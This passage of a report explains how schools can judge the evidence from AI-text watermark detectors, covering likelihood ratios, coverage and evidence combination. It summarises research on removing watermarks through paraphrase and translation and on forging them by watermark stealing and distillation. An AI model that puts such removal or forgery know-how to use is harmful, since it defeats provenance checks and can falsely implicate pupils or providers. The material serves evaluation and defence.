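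The teacher should therefore ask for the pupil's account before searching the essay. If the pupil says that the model rewrote only the conclusion, the teacher can test the conclusion and the rest separately. The teacher then has to correct for two tests instead of hundreds. A strong signal in the introduction would be evidence against the pupil's account.

### Reporting a marked share

Some detectors may report a percentage, such as "50% of this text is watermarked". In the green-list scheme, the count of green tokens alone can't establish such a figure. Suppose 55% of a text's tokens are green. Half of the text is marked if marked tokens are green 60% of the time, a quarter if they are green 70% of the time, and all of it if they are green 55% of the time. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) proves that this ambiguity is unavoidable with green lists.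 With the Gumbel-max watermark, a few strongly marked tokens produce a different spread of scores from many weakly marked ones, which makes it possible to estimate the share. However, Ye points out that the method doesn't provide intervals.

A percentage without an interval can be very misleading. With 440 green tokens out of 800, chance alone gives a 95% interval of about 51.5% to 58.5% for the underlying green share. The marked share then has this range:

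| Assumed green rate of marked tokens | Best estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% exactly | 50% | 15% to 85% |
| Anywhere from 55% to 70% | 25% to 100% | 8% to 100% |

An honest report would therefore read, "Between 8% and 100% of the tokens still carry the watermark, assuming that marked tokens are green 55% to 70% of the time." A longer text removes only some of this uncertainty. With 4,400 green tokens out of 8,000, the interval narrows to between 39% and 61% if marked tokens are green exactly 60% of the time, but only to between 20% and 100% if that rate could be anywhere from 55% to 70%.

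Ye calculates intervals for the share of documents in a collection that came from a watermarked model. The lower end requires only an accurate false positive rate, but the upper end also requires assumptions about how much of the watermark survives editing. Without those assumptions, the upper end is always 100%, because a heavily edited document can look exactly like one written by a human. In tests on edited output from two small open models, with a true share of 20%, the interval was about 14% to 38%. Ye recommends reporting the upper end under a range of assumptions, since the collection can't show which one is correct.

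Even the exact percentage of text that still carries the watermark would not measure how much the model wrote. If someone changes a quarter of an essay's words, scattered throughout, a detector that checks each token against the four before it might find the watermark in only 24% of the essay, although the model chose 75% of the words.

An estimate of the watermarked share of a text would not show whether, or how seriously, the writer misused AI. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* notes that 10% of a text may be critical in one context and unimportant in another. In a lab report, that 10% could be the interpretation of the results, which the teacher wanted to assess, or a description of the equipment. A pupil whose report is 80% watermarked may have used the model only for permitted language help.

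## What a negative result supports

A detector reports a negative when a text's score is below its threshold. A pupil's essay may have no watermark, or one too weak to reach the threshold. It may also come from a model the detector doesn't test for. Anthropic warns that failing to detect a watermark does not mean a text was made without AI.

### How AI text can test negative

There are many ways this can happen, and most don't require anyone to hide anything:

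- The product doesn't mark its text, as with ChatGPT in California.
- The model wrote the text before its provider added marking, or someone had changed the sampling settings on one of the older Claude models.
- The teacher used the wrong provider's detector.
- Someone ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computer.
- The text is very short, or is an excerpt from a longer one.
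- The subject left the model few choices of words.
- Someone edited, paraphrased or translated the text, or mixed it into other writing.
- The model supplied only the ideas, and the pupil wrote the words.

A negative result doesn't rule out text from an open-weight model. The usual watermarks are added as software picks each token, so people who run a model themselves can use software that leaves the watermark out, with no loss of quality. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues propose building the watermark into the model's parameters instead. Their detector needs about 300 tokens. In tests on two small models, the strongest attack cut the detection rate to 50% only by reducing the quality of the text to 0 out of 100. This method could help with future models, but not with copies that people have already downloaded.

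Constrained wording affects every scheme to some extent. Qin, Tu and colleagues compared eight watermarking methods in *EntroBench*, on seven tasks with three levels of freedom in word choice, and found that the methods struggled to perform consistently across the levels. The language of the text also matters. Xiang Li, of the textGrain team, told 樊 that settings tuned on English can't simply be reused for Chinese, so a school that teaches in another language needs detection rates measured in that language.

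### The likelihood ratio of a negative

To weigh a negative result, the teacher needs the coverage c, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f. Coverage is the share of comparable AI-written essays that come from watermarked models the detector tests for, and the detection rate is the share of those essays that it flags. The claim is now that AI wrote the essay, and the alternative is that the pupil wrote it without AI.

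If AI wrote the essay, the detector finds a watermark with probability c × d, so the probability of a negative is 1 − cd. If the pupil wrote it, the probability of a negative is 1 − f. Therefore

likelihood ratio of a negative = (1 − cd) / (1 − f)

This ignores the few AI essays that the detector doesn't cover but flags anyway. At a false positive rate of 1%, they change the ratio by about 0.01 at most.

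The table uses that rate and a 20% base rate of AI-written essays. The detection rates are OpenAI's for 200 tokens of unedited psychology text and for 400 tokens with a quarter of the words replaced by synonyms.

| Coverage | Detection rate | Likelihood ratio of a negative | Probability that AI wrote the essay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 | 5% |
| 50% | 80% | 0.61 | 13% |
| 50% | 17% | 0.92 | 19% |

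In the last row, a negative result gives the teacher almost no information about whether an essay is AI-written. Even in the middle row, about one in eight essays that test negative is AI-written.

Coverage limits how much a negative result can lower the odds, however good the detector is. With perfect detection and no false positives, the likelihood ratio for a negative is 1 − c, where c is coverage, so at 50% coverage a negative can at most halve the odds. A high enough positive score, by contrast, can multiply the odds by thousands.

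A detector can even report a negative result when the score is evidence of a watermark. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, marked texts average 4, and a score of 3 is 55 times as probable for a marked text as for an unmarked one. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% has a threshold of 3.09, so it reports that score as negative. It also reports a score of 0 as negative, although that score is about 3,000 times as probable for an unmarked text as for a marked one.

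### How much AI text a detector covers

Coverage depends on which products pupils use and how much of each product's text is watermarked. It is lower outside the EU, where most ChatGPT text has no watermark.

As an invented example, let 60% of a school's AI-written essays come from ChatGPT, 20% from Gemini, 10% from Claude and 10% from models with no watermark. In the EU, assume that 70% of the ChatGPT essays and 90% of the Gemini essays carry a watermark, along with all the Claude essays. If each detector finds 80% of its own provider's marked essays and has a false positive rate of 1%, the results are:

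| School and detectors used | Coverage | Likelihood ratio if all are negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside the EU, Anthropic's | 10% | 0.93 |
| In the EU, OpenAI's | 42% | 0.67 |
| In the EU, OpenAI's and Anthropic's | 52% | 0.60 |
| In the EU, all three | 70% | 0.45 |

The school can replace these usage shares with figures from an anonymous survey. The survey should ask which product pupils used and where they used it, because asking only "Do you use AI?" wouldn't help estimate coverage. Until then, 10% to 70% is a reasonable range of coverage for a rough calculation, and the school should check whether its conclusion holds at both ends.

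A negative result is weak evidence against AI use if few AI-written essays carry the watermark, however accurate the detector is. If only 2% of AI-written essays came from Mistral's watermarked models, a negative from its detector would have a likelihood ratio of 0.98, even with the high detection rate that Mistral reports.

### Paraphrase and translation

*Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of watermarks under attack in this report. Its test platform, WaterPark, covers 10 watermarking methods, 12 ways of altering text, three models and five kinds of writing. For the main results, a medium-sized open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, wrote conclusions for academic papers. The false positive rate was 1% throughout.

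The alterations included a paraphrasing model called Dipper, set to change either 20% or 40% of the wording, and machine translation into French and back. The detection rates for four of the methods were:

| Watermark | Unaltered | Dipper, 20% | Dipper, 40% | To French and back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green list based on preceding tokens | 99% | 67% | 49% | 22% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 65% | 50% | 23% |
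| Gumbel-max | 99.6% | 64% | 56% | 67% |
| One fixed green list for all positions | 99% | 98% | 88% | 92% |

The fixed green list survives best because a token's colour doesn't depend on its neighbours.

These rates are approximate. Another part of the same study gives detection rates for the ordinary green list of 95% and 86% at the two Dipper settings, instead of 67% and 49%. The SynthID-Text results also come from the researchers' own set-up, so they don't give the rates for Gemini or Claude.

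ChatGPT, a general-purpose model, lowered detection rates more than Dipper did. For each watermarking method, Liang and colleagues took 100 texts in which the detector had found the watermark and had ChatGPT paraphrase them at a similar length. After one paraphrase, the detection rate was below 30% for every method they tested. After a few more, it was below 15% even for the more resilient methods. At a detection rate of 30%, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.71 with full coverage and 0.86 with half coverage.

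#### An older, more hopeful result

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion about the green list. When GPT-3.5 and Dipper paraphrased watermarked passages, a random paraphrased passage outscored a random human-written one more than 85% of the time at 200 tokens (an AUC above 0.85) and more than 90% at 600. They also paid 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked text and offered prizes for removing the watermark while keeping the meaning. The students removed it more effectively than either model, but the detector still found it after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

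The two studies disagree less than they seem to. If both sets of scores follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to a detection rate of only 30% at a false positive rate of 1%, and an AUC of 0.85 to about 20%. These are close to the rates Liang and colleagues found with ChatGPT.

Longer paraphrased texts are easier to detect. Paraphrases usually keep some phrases from the original, so a little of the watermark signal survives and builds up over a long text. The students' rewritten texts scored about 4.3 on average at 800 tokens. Since the expected score grows with the square root of the length, it would be about 2.1 at 200 tokens, below even the 1% threshold. A school might therefore detect the watermark in a paraphrased 600-word essay but miss it in a single paragraph.

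How much of the watermark survives also depends on the paraphraser. GPT-3.5 often shortened long passages, cutting 600 tokens to about 300, which left less text to test. A model that reuses fewer of the original phrases also leaves less of the signal. The main tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a watermark that depends on only one preceding token, which made it more robust to rewording.

#### Paraphrasing with a marked model

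ChatGPT's text had no watermark when Liang and colleagues ran their tests. Now, if a pupil in the EU has ChatGPT paraphrase or translate an essay by Claude, the new version may carry OpenAI's watermark. The essay could then test negative with Anthropic's detector and positive with OpenAI's, and both results could be correct.

Translation is also the clearest example of how a watermark can be lost unintentionally. A pupil might have Claude explain a topic in English, then translate the explanation with a tool that doesn't watermark its output, because Polish is easier to study from. If some of the translated text ends up in an essay, the detector may well find no watermark.

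### Whether every watermark can be removed

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2024), Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved that strong watermarking is impossible under certain assumptions. A strong watermark is one that nobody can remove without noticeably lowering the quality of the text. Christ and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a "sufficiently strong adversary" can remove any language-model watermark.

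The theorem assumes that the attacker can judge whether a text is still a good response to the original prompt, and can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. It also assumes that a long enough series of these changes can reach the whole range of good responses, not just those near the starting text.

If the attacker keeps only changes that preserve quality, the text gradually becomes a nearly random choice from all the good responses, with almost no connection to the text the model wrote. A detector with a low false positive rate flags few such responses, so it will probably not flag this one. This argument applies to any watermarking scheme, and the attacker doesn't need the key.

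The theorem shows only that an attacker with these abilities can eventually remove the watermark, which may take a great many changes. It doesn't give a detection rate for real essays. Liang and colleagues note that Zhang's team tested up to 300 rounds of rewriting with a small model. A pupil who changes a few sentences has done far less, and the detector still found the watermark in many texts that Dipper had paraphrased once. Real attackers also judge quality imperfectly, and without access to the detector they can't check whether the watermark is gone.

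Christ and colleagues avoid the theorem by assuming a weaker attacker, one who is uncertain about what high-quality text looks like. Under that assumption, they prove that a watermark in a model's parameters resists removal. Someone who knew enough to train a good model could use that model instead of the watermarked one. Neither proof gives a detection rate, so a school should take its rate from tests on altered texts.

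### Who gets caught

Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that AI text used to be mostly undetectable by default, but with a good watermark, people have to make an active effort to avoid detection. A detector therefore mainly catches people who haven't made that effort.

Imagine that 100 pupils broke a school's rule on AI. Using OpenAI's detection rates for 400 tokens, the expected results are:

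| What the pupils did | Number of pupils | Chance of a positive | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handed in marked text unchanged | 50 | 92% | 46 |
| Replaced a quarter of the words with synonyms | 30 | 17% | 5 |
| Used an unmarked model | 20 | 1% | 0 or 1 |

About 90% of the pupils caught handed in unchanged text, though only half of all rule-breakers did so. A head teacher who studied only the proven cases would conclude that rule-breakers hardly ever edit the text. The school would also punish pupils who know little about watermarks far more often than those who know how to avoid them.

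Pupils who think they are doing nothing wrong have no reason to hide their AI use either. Suppose another 40 pupils had permission to use a watermarked model for translation and handed in the output unchanged. About 37 of them would test positive. This group would make up 29% of the 140 pupils who used AI, but 42% of those who tested positive.

Selection can also make a policy look more successful than it is. If 30 of the 50 pupils who handed in unchanged text switch to an unmarked model the next year, the number caught falls from about 51 to 24, even though the same 100 pupils are still breaking the rule. Because the school's coverage has fallen, a negative result is now weaker evidence that a pupil followed the rule.

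### Why a negative does not suggest removal

A teacher who already suspects a pupil would be wrong to treat a negative as a sign of guilt by assuming that the pupil removed the watermark from an essay that sounds like AI. The probabilities show why. They again use OpenAI's rates for 400 tokens, and the starting probabilities are invented.

| What happened | Probability before the test | Chance of a negative | Probability after a negative |
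| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The pupil wrote the essay without AI | 80% | 99% | 88.9% |
| A marked model wrote it, unchanged | 10% | 8% | 0.9% |
| A marked model wrote it, and the pupil replaced a quarter of the words | 5% | 83% | 4.7% |
| An unmarked model wrote it | 5% | 99% | 5.6% |

The negative result slightly lowers the probability that the pupil weakened a watermark by editing, from 5% to 4.7%. Honest essays almost always test negative, so a negative result can't be evidence that the pupil weakened a watermark. Suspecting the pupil of this requires separate evidence, such as a version history that shows the pupil pasting in a whole essay and then swapping words throughout.

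The negative result lowers the probability that AI wrote the essay from 20% to 11%, which helps the pupil but does not clear them. If the teacher has other strong evidence, such as an admission, a negative result with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 will rarely outweigh it.

A negative result is much stronger evidence against a specific allegation. Suppose the teacher alleges that the pupil copied all 600 words from Claude Opus 5.5 last week and changed nothing. Coverage is now 100%, and in the green-list example the detector would miss such an essay less than 1% of the time. The negative result therefore has a likelihood ratio below 0.01, and the teacher should normally drop the allegation. If the teacher then claims that the pupil must have paraphrased the essay or used another model, that is a new allegation, and the negative result does not support it.

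## Forged, inherited and copied watermarks

A detector can correctly find a model's watermark in the work of a pupil who never used that model. Suppose an 800-token essay gets a p-value of 0.000000008 from Anthropic's detector, and the pupil insists that they have never used Claude. Chance is not a serious explanation, but the pupil may have quoted marked text, worked with a partner who used Claude, or used a different model that was trained on Claude's output. Someone may even have forged the watermark. Tamim and Khan (2026) point out in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* that a detected mark could come from direct generation, inheritance or forgery, which makes it hard to give a court a stable error rate.

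### Forging the pattern

Forging a watermark means producing text that a provider's detector accepts, without using the provider's key or model. *MarkSec* (2026), a framework for testing attacks on watermarks, treats forgery separately from removal because forgery leads to false attribution. A forger needs only a rough idea of which words the key favours, not the key itself, and can learn a little more about those words from every answer the watermarked model produces.

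Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, measured how well watermarks can be forged. They put five green-list watermarks on two versions of Meta's open Llama model and collected 30,000 responses, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024. They then had a different open model write forgeries, without access to the detector. A forgery counted as a success only if GPT-4 rated the writing good enough and the detector, set to a false positive rate of 0.1%, flagged it.

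| How the scheme chooses the green list | Successful forgeries |
| --- | --- |
| One fixed list for all positions | 79% to 85% |
| From one preceding token, with red tokens banned | 89% to 97% |
| From one preceding token, with green tokens favoured | 82% to 96% |
| From three preceding tokens and the candidate itself (SelfHash) | 81% to 87% |
| From the sum of three preceding tokens | 54% to 77% |

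Researchers had considered the SelfHash watermark safe from forgery. Forged SelfHash text had median p-values of about one in a billion or lower, so a tiny p-value rules out chance but not forgery. The forger did nearly as well after learning from about 10,000 of the marked model's responses as from 30,000. It did just as well on harmful requests, including ones the marked model would have refused.

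Claude and Gemini use a SynthID-type watermark instead of a green list. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) states that this kind of attack won't work on a rigorously unbiased scheme. A SynthID-type watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over many keys, but not when a provider keeps one key for months. That key always favours the same candidates after the same few words, which leaves a pattern an attacker could learn.

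Later research supports this concern. *DITTO* (2025) forged the watermark of a research version of SynthID-Text by training another model on watermarked text. *RLSpoofer* (2026) tested six schemes, including some that, like SynthID-Text, change how the model samples but leave its probabilities unchanged. Its forging model learned from only 100 human texts paired with watermarked paraphrases, and succeeded 62% of the time on one scheme.

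All these tests used open models that the researchers had watermarked themselves. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone forging the text watermark of Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT. This is only mildly reassuring, because two of the three watermarks are a few months old, few people have a detector that could confirm a forgery, and a successful forger might not disclose it.

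Forgery is probably rare in schools, mostly because a malicious classmate can frame a pupil more easily by having Claude write an essay and submitting it under the pupil's name. The watermark in that essay will be genuine, but the school can protect itself by checking which account submitted the file, and when. Forging a watermark is more useful for text that the model would refuse to write, such as a threat that someone wants to blame on the provider. Platforms and courts therefore have more reason than teachers to consider forgery.

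### Marked text with a few words changed

Editing a genuine marked text to change its meaning is simpler still. Pang and colleagues give the example of a marked biography of Alan Turing, altered to change him from a British scientist born in 1912 who contributed to mathematical biology into an American born in 1950 who contributed to musicology. The detector gives both versions a z-score of 5.98.

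The researchers then had GPT-4 edit marked passages slightly to make them false, and 94% of the altered passages still scored above the detection threshold of 4. Of the 100 they read, 92 were fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning to the original. In another test, they inserted offensive words at random. A typical 200-token passage still tested positive with at least 40 offensive tokens inserted.

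A few edits can change the meaning of a watermarked text while leaving the watermark detectable. If someone changes ten words in a marked 800-token text, and each change disturbs five tokens, at most 50 tokens lose their signal. The expected score falls only from 5.66 to 5.30, and the p-value is still below one in ten million. Inserting a single "not" would lower the score even less, and could reverse the text's conclusion.

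A positive result on a threatening letter therefore doesn't show that the model wrote the threat. Highlighting the marked words won't settle the question, because a detector can't tell from one word alone whether the model wrote it. Making watermarks harder to remove worsens the problem, since a mark that survives a pupil's honest corrections also survives a malicious change of the same size. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes this as a general conflict between resisting removal and resisting forgery.

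### Marks inherited by other models

Developers often train one model on the output of another, a practice called distillation. The new model, called the student, picks up some of the first model's word preferences, which can include its watermark. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) named this effect radioactivity and showed that watermarked text leaves detectable traces in models fine-tuned on it. According to Puccetti, the traces can be statistically significant even if only 5% of the training data was watermarked. Meta's Sander and colleagues found that the TextSeal watermark also passes to student models, and they present this as a way for a company to detect unauthorised training on its model's output.

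Proving that a model learned from marked text is much easier than finding the mark in one essay, because an investigator can collect as much of the model's output as they like. Suppose marked text has 60% green tokens, as before, and consider two invented student models:

| Source of the text | Green share | Expected z, 800 tokens | Chance of a positive at the 0.1% threshold | Expected z, one million tokens |
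| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked model | 60% | 5.66 | Over 99% | 200 |
| Student, strong inheritance | 55% | 2.83 | About 40% | 100 |
| Student, weak inheritance | 51% | 0.57 | About 0.6% | 20 |

A million tokens of output would show beyond doubt that either student model had inherited the watermark. For a single essay, a positive result is about 170 times as likely if the text came from the watermarked model as it is if the text came from the weak student model, but only 2.5 times as likely as it is if the text came from the strong student model. A teacher can't tell which case applies, but the provider could find out by running its detector on the student model's output.

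Attackers can also use inheritance to forge watermarks. *Unified attacks to large language model watermarks* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses distillation to forge or remove a watermark while preserving the student model's general performance. Tamim and Khan report that the watermarks it targets include SynthID-Text.

The pupil who denies using Claude could therefore be telling the truth and still have handed in AI text. If the course bans all AI, it makes little difference which model wrote the essay. But if the school provides one approved model and bans the rest, and the approved model's developer trained it on Claude's output, the pupil may have broken no rule. The school can accurately allege that the text came from Claude or from a model trained on its output. To allege that it came from Claude itself, the school needs other evidence, such as a conversation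 in the pupil's account.

### Copied and co-written text

Copying text doesn't change its words, so the watermark is copied too. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that communications teams could put Claude's watermark on press releases written by people, just by having Claude clean them up or translate them. A reporter who has never used Claude could then copy the watermark into an article by pasting two paragraphs from such a release.

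Some publishers may watermark human writing on purpose. Fernandez and colleagues studied how a rights holder can watermark a book by having a model reword it, in order to find out later who trained on it. Such a watermark would normally use the rights holder's own key, so Anthropic's detector would not pick it up. A shared detector that tests many keys might, so its report should name the key that matched.

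Short quotations seldom cause a positive result in a long text. If a pupil quotes 200 watermarked tokens in an 800-token essay, the expected score is 1.41, and the chance of a positive result at a 0.1% false-positive threshold is about 5%. If a partner had Claude write half of a joint essay of the same length, the chance is about 40%.

A watermark detection in joint work can't identify who used the model. If three pupils hand in a report together, the score is equally probable whichever of them used Claude, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1. A shared document that records each person's changes is far better evidence. If the pupil may have quoted the marked passage, the teacher can search the web for it. If it appears on an older page, copying may explain the whole result. The pupil might then have plagiarised, which is a different allegation from using AI.

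### The ceiling on the likelihood ratio

Copied, inherited and forged marks limit how strongly any positive result can support an allegation of misuse. Let q be the probability that an honest pupil's essay carries a real watermark strong enough to detect. "Honest" means that the pupil did not do what the teacher alleges. An honest essay tests positive either because it carries such a mark, or because it doesn't and the detector makes a false positive, at rate f:

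probability of a positive if the pupil is honest = q + (1 − q)f

If the pupil did misuse the model, the probability of a positive is at most 1. So

likelihood ratio for misuse ≤ 1 / (q + (1 − q)f) ≈ 1 / (q + f)

| Honest essays with a detectable mark (q) | Ceiling if f = 1% | If f = 0.1% | If f = 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 500 | 910 |
| 1% | 50 | 91 | 99 |
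| 5% | 17 | 20 | 20 |

With q at 1%, the ratio cannot exceed 100, however small the provider makes the false positive rate. At a base rate of 2%, a school that overlooked q and used a ratio of 10,000 would calculate a 99.5% probability of misuse, when the correct figure is at most 67%.

William Thompson, Franco Taroni and Colin Aitken made the same argument about DNA evidence in 2003. A DNA profile might match only one unrelated person in a billion. But if the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 1,000 comparisons, through mislabelling or contamination, a reported match has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1,000. Unlike the laboratory, which makes a mistake about the sample, a watermark detector is correct when it finds a real mark in an honest text.

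#### Whether a high score gets around it

In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a score of 6 was nine million times as probable for a marked text as for an unmarked one. If q is 1%, and honest marked texts score as high as dishonest ones, the same score is only 100 times as probable for a dishonest text as for an honest one.

The watermark in an honest text is sometimes weaker, though, and then a high score does help. Suppose every honest marked essay is a joint essay in which a partner's half came from Claude. A score of 5.66 is about 55 times as probable for a fully marked essay as for one of these, so the ceiling at that score is about 5,500. But an honest translation is marked throughout, so the score can't be used to tell it apart from an essay that Claude composed. When the score is known, q should therefore count only honest texts whose mark could plausibly produce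 that score.

#### Estimating q

A school can build an estimate of q from the ways in which honest essays acquire a mark. As an invented example, take 1,000 honest essays and a false positive rate of 0.1%:

- 40 essays quote a marked passage of 200 tokens, and about two of them test positive.
- Eight are joint essays in which a partner had Claude write half, and about three test positive.
- Three are permitted translations by Claude, and all three test positive.

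That makes eight, so q is 0.8% and the ceiling is about 110. If the school removes quotations before testing, q falls to 0.6% and the ceiling rises to about 140. If it also handles declared translations separately, q falls to 0.3% and the ceiling rises to about 250. These precautions take little effort, and at this level they strengthen a positive result more than any further cut in the false positive rate could.

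The estimate will need updating as more websites and press releases carry watermarks, because more honest writers will copy marked text without knowing it. If q rose to 3%, the ceiling would be about 32.

### Defences and their privacy costs

Several additions to an ordinary watermark could help to rule out forgery or copying.

| Defence | What a successful check would prove | Privacy cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
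| Signed metadata | The provider's system produced or processed exactly this text | Low, unless the signed record names the user |
| Public signature in the wording | The provider's model produced the signed passage | Anyone can test anyone else's writing |
| Tampering test | The pattern fits unforged output | Low |
| Key rotation | The period in which the model wrote the marked words | Very low |
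| Provider logs | The model gave this text, or a very similar one, to a particular account at a particular time | High, because the provider must keep and search everyone's output |

#### Signatures

To create signed metadata, the provider hashes the text and signs the hash with a private key. Nobody can forge the signature without that key, and changing one comma in the text invalidates it. But the metadata is lost when someone copies the text into another document. The sample record in Puccetti's study includes the author's email address, so such a record could easily identify the user.

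A signature can also be part of the wording. Puccetti describes a scheme by Fairoze and colleagues in which software keeps regenerating text until the words encode a signature that anyone can check without a secret key. Pang and colleagues note that such marks usually survive editing less well.

A provider could add a signature to a robust watermark, but Puccetti points out that an attacker can strip the signature and alter the text while leaving the watermark in place. An honest pupil who copies an answer into a word processor also loses the signature, so a text with a watermark but no signature is not necessarily a forgery.

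#### Marks tied to the content

Some schemes tie the mark closely to the original text so that alterations can be detected. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) combines a public detector with a private one. Forging or removing the mark by exploiting the public detector changes the public score much more than the private one, and a tampering test checks for this mismatch. Paraphrasing without knowledge of the detector tends to move both scores together, so the test doesn't flag it as forgery. The results were similar on models from two families, except for rephrasing attacks. Inserting "not" into a long text would barely move either score, so this test would probably miss it.

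#### Keys and scores

Using several keys at once makes the pattern harder to learn. In tests by Pang and colleagues, three keys reduced the success rate of forgeries from 91% to 13%, and more than seven reduced it almost to zero. But using more keys also makes the mark easier to remove. Removal succeeded 36% of the time with three keys and more than 97% with over seven. Jovanović and colleagues still forged a mark that used multiple keys, perhaps because they collected up to 24 million tokens of marked text, compared with 2.2 million in Pang's study.

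Replacing the key regularly also dates the text. If a pupil wrote an essay in November and its watermark uses a key that the provider retired in September, the marked words must be older than the essay, or come from a forger or a model trained on watermarked text. Replacing keys wouldn't stop a forger who can learn a new one for $42, but each forgery would work only while the detector accepted that key for text of that date.

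Exact detector scores help both schools and forgers. When Pang and colleagues let a forger consult a detector that returned scores, 85% to 98% of forgeries succeeded, at about three queries per token. They then added random noise to the score, keeping it the same for each text so that repeated queries couldn't average it out. This cut successful forgeries to zero and reduced the detector's accuracy only from 98.2% to 97.2%. A provider could therefore give verified schools slightly noisy scores and limit the number of queries. Withholding scores altogether also protects against forgers, but it harms pupils with weak positives because schools can't see that the evidence is weak.

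#### Provider logs

A provider can best defend against both forgery and alteration by logging every text its model generates and searching the logs for one similar to the text in question. If that text contains a threat, the logged version would show whether the model wrote it or someone added it later. If the logs were complete and contained nothing similar, the watermark would probably be inherited, forged or present only in a short copied passage. In practice, logs lack any conversations the provider has deleted or agreed not to keep.

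A match in the provider's log can also mislead. If a pupil writes an essay alone and asks Claude to correct the commas, the log will contain the whole essay as Claude's output. The provider could tell who wrote it first only from the pupil's message, so it would have to store and search users' messages as well as the model's output.

Puccetti expects schools to make more use of self-contained AI systems whose logs tutors can read. These systems limit monitoring to schoolwork, but they don't cover a pupil who uses Claude at home. The school can ask that pupil to show the relevant conversation, which exposes far less than searching everyone's output. A pupil who never used Claude has no conversation to show, so the school shouldn't count its absence against them.

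## Combining evidence and deciding when to act

A watermark can't show whether the author behaved badly, as Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* points out. The teacher therefore also needs evidence about the pupil, and must combine it with the detector result without counting the same evidence twice.

### What other evidence can show about the pupil

The teacher can estimate a likelihood ratio for each item, though usually only roughly. The figures below are invented.

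A document's version history shows when each part of the text was added. Suppose 60% of pupils who have Claude compose an essay paste most of it in at once, and 10% of honest pupils do the same because they wrote theirs in another program. A single large paste then has a likelihood ratio of 6. A gradual history has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.9, or 0.44, which favours the pupil. But *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI agents can now write and revise a document over time, leaving a history that looks human.

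Drafts and notes can show that the pupil worked out the argument before a model put it into words. Missing drafts are weak evidence, because many honest pupils keep none. If 85% of cheating pupils and 70% of honest ones have no drafts, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. Bassett's team also considers it unfair to penalise pupils for not keeping records unless the school told them in writing beforehand to do so.

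A cited source that doesn't exist suggests that the pupil took at least the reference from a model and didn't check it. The rest of the essay may still be the pupil's own. Submitting an invented reference is misconduct anyway, as Bassett and colleagues note, so the school may not need to decide whether AI was involved. The school should first check that the reference isn't a real source with a mistyped title.

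An interview about the work tests whether the pupil understands it. Someone who wrote an essay can usually explain why they chose one example over another. But an honest pupil may do badly because of nerves, and one who has carefully studied an essay Claude wrote may do well. To judge how much a poor answer means, the interviewer can ask a few other pupils the same questions.

Account records are the most direct evidence of what the pupil asked for. A saved conversation can show whether Claude received only an essay question or a finished draft. It also connects the model to an account, though several people may share that account.

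A pupil's earlier writing shows what they could do at the time. Bassett and colleagues object that writing improves with feedback and practice, and that staff who already suspect a pupil will see any improvement as cheating. The teacher can partly meet this objection by checking how much other pupils' writing changed over the same period. If a quarter of honest pupils improved as much, the likelihood ratio for the improvement cannot exceed 4.

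The same critics warn that pupils may confess under pressure, and rightly argue that a confession doesn't validate the detector, because one correct case doesn't measure its error rate. But a freely given admission with details, such as the prompt, is strong evidence about the pupil, whatever led the school to ask. Asking a chatbot whether it wrote the essay is useless, because language models can't reliably identify their own output.

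### When likelihood ratios can be multiplied

For two items of evidence, A and B, the general rule is:

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B given A

"Given A" means that the teacher calculates the second ratio only among cases where A has happened. Multiplying the separate ratios is correct only if A doesn't change the probability of B under either claim. Both ratios must also compare the same two claims, so a teacher can't multiply a ratio of 950 for "the text carries the watermark" by a ratio of 6 for "the pupil had Claude compose the essay".

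Running the same detector on the same text again adds no evidence. Tamim and Khan note that watermark detectors always give the same score for the same input. After one positive, a second is certain whether or not the text is marked, so the second has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the first positive has a ratio of 80, the combined ratio is still 80, not 80 × 80 = 6,400.

A second style detector adds little evidence if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Bassett and colleagues compare consulting several style detectors to asking a group of phrenologists for a diagnosis. Suppose the second detector flags only 1% of human essays overall, but half of those that the first one wrongly flagged. If it also flags 95% of the AI essays that the first one caught, its agreement with the first has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 (95% / 50%), not 95 (95% / 1%).

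How much a watermark detector and a style detector's agreement adds to the evidence depends on the claim, though it looks more impressive because the two work differently. Suppose 1% of honest essays are permitted translations by Claude and people wrote the rest without AI. Suppose also that the watermark detector flags 95% of Claude's text and 0.1% of human text, while the style detector flags 90% of Claude's text and 1% of human text.

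| Result | Probability if Claude composed the essay | Probability if the pupil is honest | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark positive | 95% | 1.05% | 91 |
| Style positive | 90% | 1.9% | 48 |
| Both positive | 85.5% | 0.86% | 100 |

The true combined ratio is 100. Multiplying the first two ratios would give more than 4,000, which is too high because nearly all the honest essays with a positive watermark result are translations, and the style detector flags those too. The style detector does help to rule out chance. For the narrower claim that Claude chose the words, the separate ratios are 950 and 90, and the teacher can multiply them if the two detectors' false positives are unrelated.

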